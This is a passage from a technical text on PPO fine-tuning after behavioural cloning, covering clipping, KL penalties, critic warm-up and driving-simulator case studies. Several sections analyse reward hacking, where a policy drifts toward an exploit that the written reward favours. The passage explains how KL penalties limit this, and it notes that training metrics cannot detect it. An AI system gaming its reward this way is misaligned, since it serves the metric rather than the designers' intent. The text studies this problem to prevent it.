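Clipping also slows the growth of rare actions, because the limit is proportional to the old probability. An action with a probability of 50% can reach 60% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but one with a probability of 0.1% can reach only 0.12%. If the cloned policy brakes hard for half-open doors one time in a thousand, and each batch raises that probability exactly to the limit, it takes 35 batches to reach 50%. Each of those batches also has to include some hard braking. Wang and colleagues warn that this can trap a policy that starts out poor in a bad local optimum. This is another reason to make sure the robot's cloning covers the operators' rarer actions.

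### What clipping does not limit

PPO's clipping only removes a sample's own incentive to move its ratio further beyond the limit. Other samples can still move it, and so can momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones. The new policy can therefore move further from the old one than the usual description of PPO suggests. Wang and colleagues proved that a step will push an already clipped ratio even further out if the gradient of the whole batch points that way. This condition held for 25% to 45% of more than a million samples, depending on the task. With a nominal ceiling of 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task they measured. On three of the tasks, over 30% of the ratios were out of range by the end of the updates on a batch.

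They also proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even if the ratio stays within the limits. Take a state in which the old policy drives straight on with probability 0.5, slows down with probability 0.3 and brakes hard with probability 0.2, and suppose the batch contains only an example of driving straight on. An update could leave that probability at 0.5 but raise slowing down to 0.4999 and lower hard braking to 0.0001, so that the robot almost never brakes hard in that state. The ratio for the recorded action is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, yet the KL divergence is about 1.4, and it grows without limit as the probability of hard braking approaches zero. This is a constructed worst case, and the theorem doesn't imply that training will normally produce one. But a batch can easily miss a safety behaviour that the policy seldom uses.

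Wang and colleagues' method, Truly PPO, makes two changes to PPO. It uses the KL divergence, rather than the ratio, to decide when the policy has moved too far, and it then applies a penalty that pushes the policy back. Truly PPO reached the target score on the simulated walker task after 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. On the easier swimming task, it learned faster than PPO but ended with a slightly lower average reward.

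The clip matters, even though it is imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier attributed PPO's performance to implementation tricks such as reward scaling. But when Wang and colleagues kept the tricks and either removed the clip or loosened it to ε = 0.6, training failed on every task. Both the clip and the tricks seem necessary in standard PPO.

### The case for dropping the clip

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) argue in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* that the important thing is to stop reusing each batch soon enough. When they trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with ε = 0.1 and a gradually falling learning rate, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. Training for more epochs on each batch widened the range further.

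Their alternative, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), maximises the plain surrogate objective without clipping. After each epoch, it computes the average of |ρ − 1| over the samples. If the average exceeds 0.25, meaning that more than about one-eighth of the probability has moved from some actions to others, ESPO discards the batch and collects a new one. Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement that depends on this average, which is much easier to estimate than TRPO's worst case over all states.

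ESPO clearly beat PPO on four of the harder robot tasks, including Ant and a simulated humanoid, and on three humanoid tasks from another benchmark. But PPO also improved on several tasks when Sun and colleagues kept the clip and stopped the epochs once the estimated KL divergence passed 0.01. On Ant, PPO with ten parallel workers did better than ESPO with one. With ten workers each, the two methods performed about equally well.

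Wang and colleagues' training collapsed without the clip, but they had put nothing in its place. Together, the experiments suggest that training needs some limit on how far each batch can move the policy, and that the limit doesn't have to be a clip. For a designer using a standard PPO library, adding early stopping is a much smaller change than replacing the objective.

*BandPO* (2026) still describes clipping as the dominant approach for language models. Several recent methods try to improve on it, though none has yet displaced it. They are motivated by the fact that the ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2 and clipping applies, though the policy has hardly changed. If a common token falls from 0.95 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.84, which is within the limits, though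 the probability of choosing any other token has risen from 0.05 to 0.20. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore blocks an update only if the divergence over the distribution is too large and the token's ratio is already moving away from 1. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) argues that this still judges the direction of movement from a single token. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the clip with a smooth quadratic penalty.

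### What the theory can guarantee

PPO was widely used for years before anyone could prove much about it. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) attributes the limited theory to the clip, the bias of the surrogate objective and the reuse of data. It proves convergence for a simplified form of PPO that still reuses reshuffled data, but assumes that the error in the advantage estimates is bounded.

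*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the analysis to a critic that learns at the same time as the policy. A poor critic gives the policy misleading advantages, and every change in the policy changes the returns that the critic has to predict. Su and colleagues prove upper limits on the average, over training, of both the squared size of the return's gradient and the squared distance between the critic and the best critic for the current policy. A small gradient means that no small change to the policy would improve the return much, though a better policy may still exist.

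Some of the error in their bound fades with more updates, and some doesn't. The lasting part for the policy includes three terms:

- Reusing a finite batch adds an error that shrinks as the batch grows.
- Policy drift adds an error proportional to κ(1 + √H)², where κ (kappa) is the allowed KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch, and H is the number of steps in an episode.
- Clipping adds an error proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², with the same constant.

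For the corridor, H is 200, so the drift term contains a factor of 229. With ε = 0.2, the clipping term contains a factor of 36, and reducing ε to 0.1 raises that to 121. Clipping also distorts the gradient by leaving out samples, so a tighter clip is not necessarily safer. Lowering κ reduces both terms. But these are upper limits, and the real distortion may not follow the same pattern.

The bound also depends on how fast the critic learns. It multiplies every source of error by 1/(1 − c), where c grows with the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's. At c = 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and at c = 0.9 it is 10. This favours a critic that learns faster than the policy, although Su and colleagues warn against inferring a universal ratio from it. In a small experiment on an eight-step task, the interaction between the critic and clipping produced about five times as much error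 with a slow critic as with a fast one.

The proven rate of convergence is slow. With suitable settings, halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates and about 11 times as many fresh episodes. The proof also assumes that every action keeps some minimum probability, that the critic can represent the true values exactly, and that the implementation doesn't rescale the advantages, though many do. Su and colleagues say it doesn't cover neural-network PPO in general. Their analysis is more useful for showing which settings interact than for choosing exact values.

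### Settings and warning signs

These are the original settings from Schulman and colleagues' PPO experiments:

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 |
| Steps per batch | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Epochs per batch | 10 | 3 |
| Samples per gradient step | 64 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00025, falling to 0 |
| γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |

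Training uses 320 gradient steps on each batch for the robots and 12 for Atari, a far larger difference than in the other settings. The clip has no effect on the first step because every ratio is still 1, so a learning rate that is much too high can damage the policy before clipping starts.

The robot settings were for small networks that began with random weights. A cloned policy already has skills it could lose, so it makes sense to start with fewer epochs and a lower learning rate. Sun and colleagues found that PPO failed on their tasks with a constant learning rate and needed one that decreased during training. For a humanoid that had to run and steer, Schulman and colleagues instead adjusted the learning rate automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target.

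The KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch is the most useful number to watch. Averaging ln(old probability / new probability) over the recorded actions estimates it with almost no extra computation. On a simulated hopping robot, the first PPO update produced a divergence of about 0.02, and 0.01 is a common threshold for stopping the epochs early. The average can hide a few states where the policy has changed completely, so the designers should also log the largest value, or measure the divergence separately in states that matter for safety, such as those near half-open doors. The limit also applies only to one batch at a time, so small updates that each stay within it can still add up to a large departure from the cloned policy, which the next section discusses.

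The fraction of clipped samples is a rougher guide. If it stays at zero, the clip is doing nothing, and the updates may be smaller than they need to be. If it climbs steeply from one epoch to the next, the batch has probably been reused enough. No single level signals danger for every task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO still learned on some tasks where more than 30% of ratios ended up out of range. Comparing the fraction with earlier, healthy runs of the same system is more informative. Some libraries count every ratio outside the limits, while others count only the samples whose gradient the clip has removed.

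A rising error in the critic's predictions is another bad sign, because it means the advantages are becoming less reliable. But none of these measurements can detect reward hacking, which can happen even when the KL divergence is low, few samples are clipped and the critic predicts very accurately.

If the divergence jumps, the first things to reduce are the number of epochs and the learning rate. In one form of Su and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the divergence grows with the square of each, so halving either one cuts the bound to a quarter. Tightening ε is less dependable, for the reasons above. If the return has already collapsed, going back to a saved checkpoint is better than continuing to train, because the damaged policy would collect the new training data.

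## Moving from cloning to PPO without losing what was learned

When PPO replaces cloning, a policy's success rate often falls before it rises, and sometimes it doesn't recover. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the early fall "initial unlearning" in *FORCE*. Several groups have published precautions against it, but few have tested each one separately.

### Why performance drops at the start

Cloning trains a policy but no critic, so PPO starts with a critic whose predictions are arbitrary, and the first advantages are mostly noise. They can also be biased. Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.1 for each step at full speed, and the untrained critic predicts zero everywhere. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by 0.94 for every step of delay. Driving on at full speed gives an advantage of 1.68, while first stopping for one second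 at a half-open door gives 0.91. Unless people often step out in that batch, the first updates make the robot less likely to stop at doors. A trained critic would offset this, because its prediction would fall whenever the robot approached a half-open door at speed.

Exploration causes another part of the drop. Designers often evaluate a cloned policy by its most likely action in each state, but PPO samples actions from the policy. The extra variation takes the robot into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where its actions are less reliable, so performance drops before the first update. Testing the policy with and without sampling before training shows how much of the drop comes from this noise rather than from bad updates later.

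A pretrained critic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues studied robot policies with a critic trained only on recorded demonstrations. Instead of PPO, they used a form of Q-learning that deliberately kept the critic's estimates low for actions missing from the recordings. Once the robot started acting on its own, its returns were on a different scale from those estimates, so a mediocre new action could look better than a good old one whose value was still too low. The critic had also not been trained on many of the states the policy now visited.

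### Training the critic first

The most direct remedy is a *critic warm-up*. The designers freeze the policy, let it act, and train only the critic on the returns it collects. They start changing the policy once the critic's predictions are good enough. A common measure is the *explained variance*,

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where R is the return that followed a state and V is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that predicts the same number everywhere scores 0.

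Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *ADAPT* to train a simulated robot that navigates dark factories by sound and depth readings. Their warm-up ends when the explained variance has exceeded 0.5 for three updates in a row, or after 100 updates at most. They designed it to keep poorly calibrated advantages from damaging the cloned policy, without training the critic longer than necessary.

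Some other choices in *ADAPT* serve the same purpose. The critic receives the fraction of the step budget that remains, because the same surroundings are worth less with five actions left than with ninety. It shares most of its layers with the policy, but its errors don't change those layers. Its learning rate is 100 times that of the policy's main trainable weights, in line with the earlier finding that a critic should learn faster than the policy. The paper's main ablations vary the reward and the inputs rather than the warm-up, so they don't measure how much the warm-up contributed.

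The clearest test comes from Zhang and colleagues, again with Q-learning. Before online training, they added a small batch of the policy's own runs to the demonstrations and continued training on the mixture. Without this stage, performance fell as soon as online training began. The full method also needed fewer steps to reach 80% success on all four simulated tasks in the comparison, such as 18,000 instead of 28,000 for stacking cubes and 4,000 instead of 8,000 for pushing a cube. PPO has the same underlying problem, but its critic does a somewhat different job, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

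It is unclear how good the critic has to be. In *CADET*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to route the copper connections on circuit boards. They waited for the critic's explained variance to reach 0.9 over three iterations, with a minimum of 10 iterations and a maximum of 50.

A critic can score nearly 0.9 without having learned anything about collisions. Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for the whole corridor, spread evenly along it, and one run in a hundred includes a collision that deducts 20 points. Ignoring discounting, the reward still to come falls from 20 to 0 along the corridor, which gives it a variance of about 33. The collisions add only about 4. A critic that predicts from the remaining distance alone would score about 0.89, well above Huang and colleagues' threshold and just below Song and colleagues'. The designers should check separately that the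 critic's prediction drops in the seconds before an impact.

### Keeping early exploration close to the cloned policy

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that makes a full-size humanoid robot imitate recorded human movements. They used a form of DAgger to merge a general policy and two specialist ones into a single policy, then fine-tuned the result with PPO. As precautions, they gave the policy a small initial action noise, warmed up the critic by training it while the policy was frozen, and then unfroze the policy gradually. They kept the noise on during the warm-up so that the critic would be trained on states around the policy's usual path.

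Small noise keeps the robot near states it can handle, but it also leaves less to learn from. It also makes the same change in behaviour much more likely to hit PPO's clip or trigger early stopping, because the KL divergence between two bell curves of the same width σ is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between their centres. If an update raises the delivery robot's average speed by 0.05 metres per second, the divergence is 0.03 when σ is 0.2, and 0.5 when σ is 0.05. A designer who narrows the noise will probably need a lower learning rate too.

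In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised success on a difficult set of unseen movements from 92.95% to 94.89%. But on balance-critical movements from the training set, such as standing on one leg, success fell from 94.73% to 92.55%. The robot's commands also became jerkier, with a standard measure of step-to-step change rising from 0.66 to 1.03. The reward at this stage had no smoothness term to discourage this. Jiang and colleagues describe no penalty for departing from the merged policy, and they didn't test the low noise, the warm-up and the gradual unfreezing separately.

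A more cautious option is to keep the policy frozen. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on that adjusts a robot policy's internal representation in states associated with past failures and is meant to leave it alone elsewhere. The add-on is trained by supervised learning on demonstrations and recorded runs, not by reinforcement learning. It raised average success on four simulated tasks from 49.5% to 60.5%, while fine-tuning the policy with PPO reached 55.75%. Freezing the policy prevents forgetting, but the add-on can still intervene at the wrong moment.

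### Continuing to clone during reinforcement learning

Instead of stopping the cloning loss when PPO begins, designers can add the two together. The robot-hand experiments of 2017 did something similar, with a pull towards the demonstrations that faded over time. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, used

$$L(\theta) = \beta_t L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + L_{\text{BC}}(\theta), \qquad \beta_t = \tanh\left(\frac{t}{40{,}000}\right)$$

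where $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss and t counts training steps. At the start the weight on PPO is zero, so the policy only clones. The weight reaches 0.76 after 40,000 steps and 0.96 after 80,000, out of 500,000 in total. The reason for the slow start is the untrained critic.

The study makes two other changes to ordinary PPO. The policy outputs chunks of four actions, and PPO computes one probability ratio for each chunk. During training, when the policy completes a task at least as quickly as the slowest expert demonstration, that run joins the demonstration set, so the policy later clones its own successes.

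Wang and colleagues tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a reward only for success. Cloning ten demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 0.70. Plain PPO averaged 0.24 and scored zero on five of the ten tasks. The full method averaged 0.93, slightly better than the 0.89 from cloning 100 demonstrations per task. It also finished tasks faster than the cloned policy, partly by skipping detours in the demonstrations.

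The rise from 0.70 to 0.93 can't be credited to self-cloning alone, because the full method also used action chunks. On an object-pushing task, success was 0.34 after cloning, 0.77 with the full method and about 0.4 when chunks were removed. Keeping the original demonstrations but adding no new ones gave only a marginal improvement on that task, so self-cloning and chunking both seem to matter. The gradual weighting mattered less, since training with equal fixed weights was slower but ended at a similar level. Wang and colleagues describe plain PPO as collapsing, but they specify the baseline only as PPO with no additional demonstrations, so some of its zeros may come from a policy that never learned the task rather than one that forgot it.

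In self-cloning, the rule for admitting a run to the training set also acts as a second, less visible reward. Here the rule favoured fast runs, which is reasonable for a robot arm working alone. In the corridor, the same rule would favour runs in which the robot squeezed past people without slowing down, and the policy would then clone those runs as if an operator had demonstrated them. The designers would need to check each run for near misses before adding it to the set.

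### A penalty for leaving the cloned policy

A cloning loss acts only in the states in its dataset. A *KL penalty* acts in the states the policy visits now. The designers keep a frozen copy of the cloned policy as the reference policy and subtract a penalty for differing from it:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

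Here β is the fixed weight of the penalty, unrelated to the changing $\beta_t$ above. InstructGPT's training included a penalty of this kind.

Song and colleagues used it with β = 0.05. They generated 100,000 artificial circuit boards, each with a sequence of actions that routes it without breaking any design rule, and cloned those sequences. They then fine-tuned with PPO on the same boards. The table shows results on 141 real boards, averaged over four training runs. A clean board has every connection complete and no rule violations. A via is a plated hole that connects one copper layer to another, and the reward subtracts 0.2 for each one.

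| Policy | Clean boards | Gain in reward measure | Vias per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned only | 43.1% | 78.3 | 11.9 |
| Cloned, then PPO with β = 0.05 | 67.2% | 107.2 | 10.4 |
| Cloned, then PPO with no KL penalty | 64.0% | 109.1 | 7.7 |
| PPO from random weights | 38.0% | 96.0 | 4.8 |

Cloning first made a large difference, but the KL penalty didn't. The 95% confidence intervals for clean boards are 64.3% to 70.1% with the penalty and 58.6% to 69.4% without it. Removing the penalty and letting the critic's errors change the shared layers still gave 63.3%. So a policy can keep what it learned from cloning without a KL penalty, at least when the other settings are cautious. Song and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, a clip range of 0.1 and only four epochs per batch.

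The penalty did change the number of vias, as the vias column shows. The cloned policy used many more vias than the policy trained with PPO from random weights, and the penalty kept the fine-tuned policy's count close to the cloned policy's, even though each via lowered the reward. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned policy collected slightly more reward but produced slightly fewer clean boards. Reward hacking would give the same pattern, but these differences are too small to be evidence of it.

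### How small updates add up

The KL penalty and PPO's clip both discourage large changes, but the clip doesn't make the penalty unnecessary. The clip only discourages large changes from the policy that collected the latest batch, so small changes can add up over many updates. If an action's probability could grow by a factor of 1.2 at every update, 100 updates would multiply it by 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million. An action with a one in 80 million chance could therefore become nearly certain without its probability growing by more than a factor of 1.2 in any update.

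Early stopping on the KL divergence has the same limitation. Suppose the robot's speed has a σ of 0.1 metres per second. A divergence limit of 0.01 then lets each update change the average speed by at most 0.014 metres per second. But 100 updates of that size in the same direction raise the speed by 1.4 metres per second, from a walking pace to a run. The divergence from the cloned policy is then 100, because it grows with the square of the distance. If the updates went in random directions, the divergence would be around 1, but a reward that consistently favours speed will tend to push them all the same way.

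A KL penalty to a fixed copy of the cloned policy penalizes total drift from it, however many updates produced that drift. It doesn't prevent a single destructive update, which PPO's clipping is meant to prevent. FORCE also includes a KL term in its policy update, but measures it against the current policy rather than a fixed reference. This steadies each update but doesn't limit total drift.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

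For a single decision, we can work out exactly which policy a KL penalty favours. Let r(a) be the reward for action a. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

$$r(a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

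Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into a constant Z, gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward, and divides by a normalizing constant Z. Z cancels when we compare two actions, so the odds between them equal their odds under the reference policy times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

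Suppose the cloned policy has a 0.1% chance of using some exploit, and the exploit earns 2 more reward than any other action. At β = 0.3, the odds grow by a factor of e^6.67, or about 786, and the exploit's probability rises to 44%. At β = 1, the factor is only 7.4 and the probability reaches 0.7%. The table also includes a more ordinary fault, where the cloned policy already fails to brake for a half-open door 10% of the time and the written reward is 1 higher for not braking.

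| β | Exploit, starting at 0.1% | Failure to brake, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 15% |

The exploit's probability falls from 96% to 5% as β rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every weight in the reward has the same effect as halving β. Copying β from another project is therefore risky. Song and colleagues used 0.05 with automatically rescaled rewards, and the same value could be far too weak or too strong with a different reward.

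Real training won't match the table exactly. PPO has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it, and training usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum. In a task with many steps, the value of an action also includes later rewards and penalties. The formula fits language models more directly if we treat a whole response as one action, though nobody can calculate Z over every possible response.

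The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Huang and colleagues also penalise departures from the cloned policy, but they measure the divergence from the reference to the new policy, the reverse of Song and colleagues' penalty, so the formula above doesn't apply. With the reversed divergence, the exploit in the earlier example has a probability of about 50% at β = 1, instead of 0.7%. The reversed penalty depends mainly on how much probability the policy takes away from the reference's usual actions, and halving their probability adds only about 0.7β to the penalty. It is therefore weak against a rare exploit, but it grows without limit as the probability of any action the reference uses approaches zero, which makes it good at preventing the policy from losing a skill altogether. A designer worried about forgetting might prefer Huang and colleagues' direction, but one worried about new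 exploits should prefer Song and colleagues'.

Huang and colleagues also adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target of 0.06. They start β at 0.2, double it when the divergence is too high and divide it by 1.1 when the divergence is too low. This avoids having to guess the right β for a given reward scale. But if an exploit starts to earn more reward, the controller responds only to the extra divergence, so an exploit that needs little divergence can continue.

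### When the penalty restrains hacking and when it blocks improvement

The best policy depends on the reference probability and the reward, not on whether the designers would approve of the action. If the cloned policy brakes hard for a half-open door only 0.1% of the time, and braking's reward advantage of 2 is correct, then β = 1 limits braking to 0.7% as well. The penalty restrains hacking without blocking improvement only when the cloned policy already gives good behaviour a much higher probability than the exploit.

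Suppose the designers record more encounters at doors, and the cloned policy now brakes hard 5% of the time. The exploit still has a probability of 0.1%, and braking and the exploit each earn 2 more reward than driving on. At β = 0.5, the best policy brakes 73% of the time and uses the exploit 1.5% of the time. The penalty now has the intended effect because the cloned policy is 50 times as likely to brake as to use the exploit. But if the exploit earns 4 more than driving on instead of 2, the best policy uses it 45% of the time and brakes 41% of the time. To keep the exploit rarer than braking, β has to exceed the exploit's extra reward over braking divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities, which here is 2/ln 50, or about 0.51. For any fixed β, a large enough error in the reward weights in the exploit's favor will make it more common than braking.

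The penalty is much less useful against bad habits that the cloned policy already has. In the table, β = 1 keeps the rare exploit below 1%, but failures to brake still rise from 10% to 23%. The cloned policy already drives past doors without braking, so doing it more often adds little divergence. For a safety reward, these habits may be a more common danger than rare exploits, since the logs include the operators' own lapses.

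The cloned policy may also be a poor reference in states the operators seldom visited, such as when the robot has drifted towards a wall. A KL penalty still pulls the new policy towards the cloned policy's actions there, which makes it harder to learn how to recover. Even where the cloned policy acts well, the penalty measures changes in actions rather than their consequences, and missing one brake command can matter more than a hundred slightly different turns. Penalties on the states a policy visits, discussed in a later section, address this more directly.

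The critic warm-up is worth including for the delivery robot, because simulated runs take few resources and without it training would start with meaningless advantages. The KL penalty's weight, β, is harder to choose, so it makes sense to try several values in short training runs and compare them on staged encounters at doors rather than on the written reward, which would usually be highest under the weakest penalty. If the robot handles those encounters better as β falls, the penalty was blocking something useful. If the reward rises but the encounters go worse, the designers should fix the reward before loosening the penalty further. Replacing the reference with the latest policy would also give training more room, but it would make any exploit the policy had already learned part of the new reference.

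## Two driving systems fine-tuned to collide less

Apollo World, a traffic simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, combines several of the precautions from the previous section. Baidu runs a robotaxi service and tests its driving software in simulated traffic. The policy controls the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the robotaxi. These road users should behave like real ones, and so should seldom crash. *Apollo World* (Baidu World Model Team, 2026) gives the reward weights and the results after each training stage, so we can see roughly what each stage contributed.

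### Apollo World's three stages

At each step, the policy chooses a movement for every road user from a list of 2,048 short movements, which Baidu compiled from recorded trajectories. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians have separate lists. The first stage of training is behavioural cloning on about 712 million ordinary frames and 504 million frames of turns, merges and other interactions. Training samples the interactions and rarer behaviour more often.

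The second stage, closed-loop supervised fine-tuning, addresses compounding errors. During cloning, the policy always starts from a recorded history. In this stage, it moves the road users for several steps, receives the resulting positions as input, and learns to reduce the distance between its path and the recorded one. Unlike DAgger, this stage has no expert to label those positions, so the target is still the recorded path, even if a real driver in the new position would have done something else.

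Neither stage penalises collisions as such. Half a metre of error on an empty road costs as much as half a metre that puts a car into a cyclist. The third stage therefore uses PPO with six penalties:

| Penalty | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Overlap with another road user | −10 |
| Hard boundary | Crossing a barrier or similar obstacle | −10 |
| Proximity | Less than a safe gap to another road user | −2 |
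| Lateral deviation | Sideways distance from the recorded path | −1 |
| Trajectory deviation | Average distance from the recorded path, up to a cap | −0.2 |
| Slow travel | Speed below the recorded speed by a margin | −0.15 |

Three of the six penalties compare the road user with the recording, so the reward itself also encourages imitation. Baidu set PPO's clip range ε to 0.2 and the weight of the KL penalty to 0.3. It also kept two imitation losses, weighted 0.5 for matching recorded actions and 0.1 for staying near recorded states. PPO changes only the later layers because Baidu froze the ones that encode the scene. The team doesn't report the effect of removing each restraint, so we can't tell which ones mattered.

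### Fewer collisions, slightly worse imitation

The table gives results on ordinary traffic. The finished simulator has a backup planner that can overrule a bad movement, but the team switched it off for these measurements. The "ego vehicle" is the car whose driving software a simulation tests.

| Measure | Cloning | Closed-loop supervised | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.60% | 1.51% | 0.60% |
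| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Hard-boundary crossings | 0.32% | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| Goals reached | 77.3% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Average displacement error over 4 seconds | 0.79 m | 0.74 m | 0.78 m |
| Displacement error at 4 seconds | 1.58 m | 1.47 m | 1.53 m |

The supervised stage mostly improved accuracy and goal-reaching, while PPO removed 60% of the remaining collisions. But PPO also raised the average displacement error by 4 centimetres, reversing most of the 5-centimetre reduction from the supervised stage.

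Those 4 centimetres may not be much of a loss, because a driver who swerves to avoid a crash also moves away from the recorded path. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLFTSim* that displacement error is a poor reward because, once a simulated car has left its recorded path and got into danger, returning to it abruptly may not be the most realistic response. The recordings aren't always good examples either. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that the recorded path itself included a collision in about 6% of the scenes in a Waymo validation set, so a benchmark based on likeness to the recordings gave safer policies lower scores.

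Hard-boundary crossings have the same weight as collisions, but fell by only 13%. The team doesn't explain the difference. It may be because crossings were already rare, or because the frozen layers limited how much the policy could learn about boundaries, but both explanations are guesses.

A similar experiment had less success with PPO. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also used cloning, closed-loop supervised training and then reinforcement learning, but they used a benchmark's realism score directly as the reward. PPO lowered that score from 0.7734 to 0.7611, which they attribute to a critic that was hard to train. Their own simpler method compares each score with a fixed threshold and needs no critic, and it raised the score to 0.7740. Displacement error rose with both methods. Another supervised stage, added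 to bring the policy back towards the recordings, raised the realism score to 0.7746. These gains are tiny, but the fall with PPO suggests that copying Baidu's sequence of stages may not reproduce its results.

### BC-SAC, an earlier case

Waymo had combined imitation with a safety reward four years earlier, in that case to control the car under test. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic to predict the value of each action, reuses old experience and encourages varied behaviour. SAC has no probability ratio to clip, so the results aren't evidence about PPO's clipping. The paper's method, BC-SAC, alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning instead of finishing imitation first, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates.

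The reward had two terms, both in metres:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{vehicle}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance beyond the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. Passing 0.4 metres from a parked van lowers the reward by 0.6, and driving 0.3 metres inside the road edge lowers it by 0.7. A car standing still in an empty lane scores zero, the highest possible reward. Lu and colleagues deliberately left progress out of the reward and relied on imitation to keep the car moving naturally.

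The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate network ranked the segments by how likely Waymo's existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments, averaged over three runs. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road. Route progress is the distance the policy drove as a share of the distance the human driver drove.

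| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in simulation to match the situations and actions in the recordings. The paper's headline result, a 38% reduction in failures, compares BC-SAC with MGAIL on the hardest scenes. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. Over all scenes, MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC and made more progress, so the safety reward helped only where the driving was difficult.

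The choice of training scenes mattered almost as much as the reward. Cloning on the full dataset failed on 9.74% of the hardest scenes. Cloning on only the hardest tenth of the data removed about two-fifths of those failures without any reinforcement learning, but cloning on only the hardest 1% brought the failure rate back up to 7.66%, probably because there was too little data.

The last column shows the effect of the missing progress term. With reinforcement learning alone, the car covered only 71% of the distance, and adding imitation recovered much of the rest. A car that travels less far has fewer chances to crash, so as a rough correction we can divide each failure rate over all scenes by the progress on those scenes. This gives 3.7% for cloning, 3.2% for BC-SAC and 7.9% for reinforcement learning alone. BC-SAC's advantage over cloning shrinks from 23% to 14%. We can't make the same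 correction for the hardest 1%, because Lu and colleagues report progress only over all scenes.

### Changing the weights

Lu and colleagues also varied the reward and the amount of imitation, using a tenth of the difficult training data. They kept the sum of the collision and off-road weights at 2 and found that a balanced split worked best. A moderate amount of imitation worked better than either extreme. A penalty that grew steadily as the car approached danger led to fewer failures than a flat −1 at the moment of failure, and a small safety margin around vehicles and road edges helped.

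Adding a small progress reward made the car travel significantly further without a major increase in failures, but a large one made performance worse. The main policy's low progress was therefore at least partly due to its reward, and safety didn't require all of it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *PerlAD* when they added a progress term worth at most 1 to a reward that deducted 30 for hitting a vehicle. Collisions fell from 0.21 to 0.09 per 100 metres, though they tested on only ten routes.

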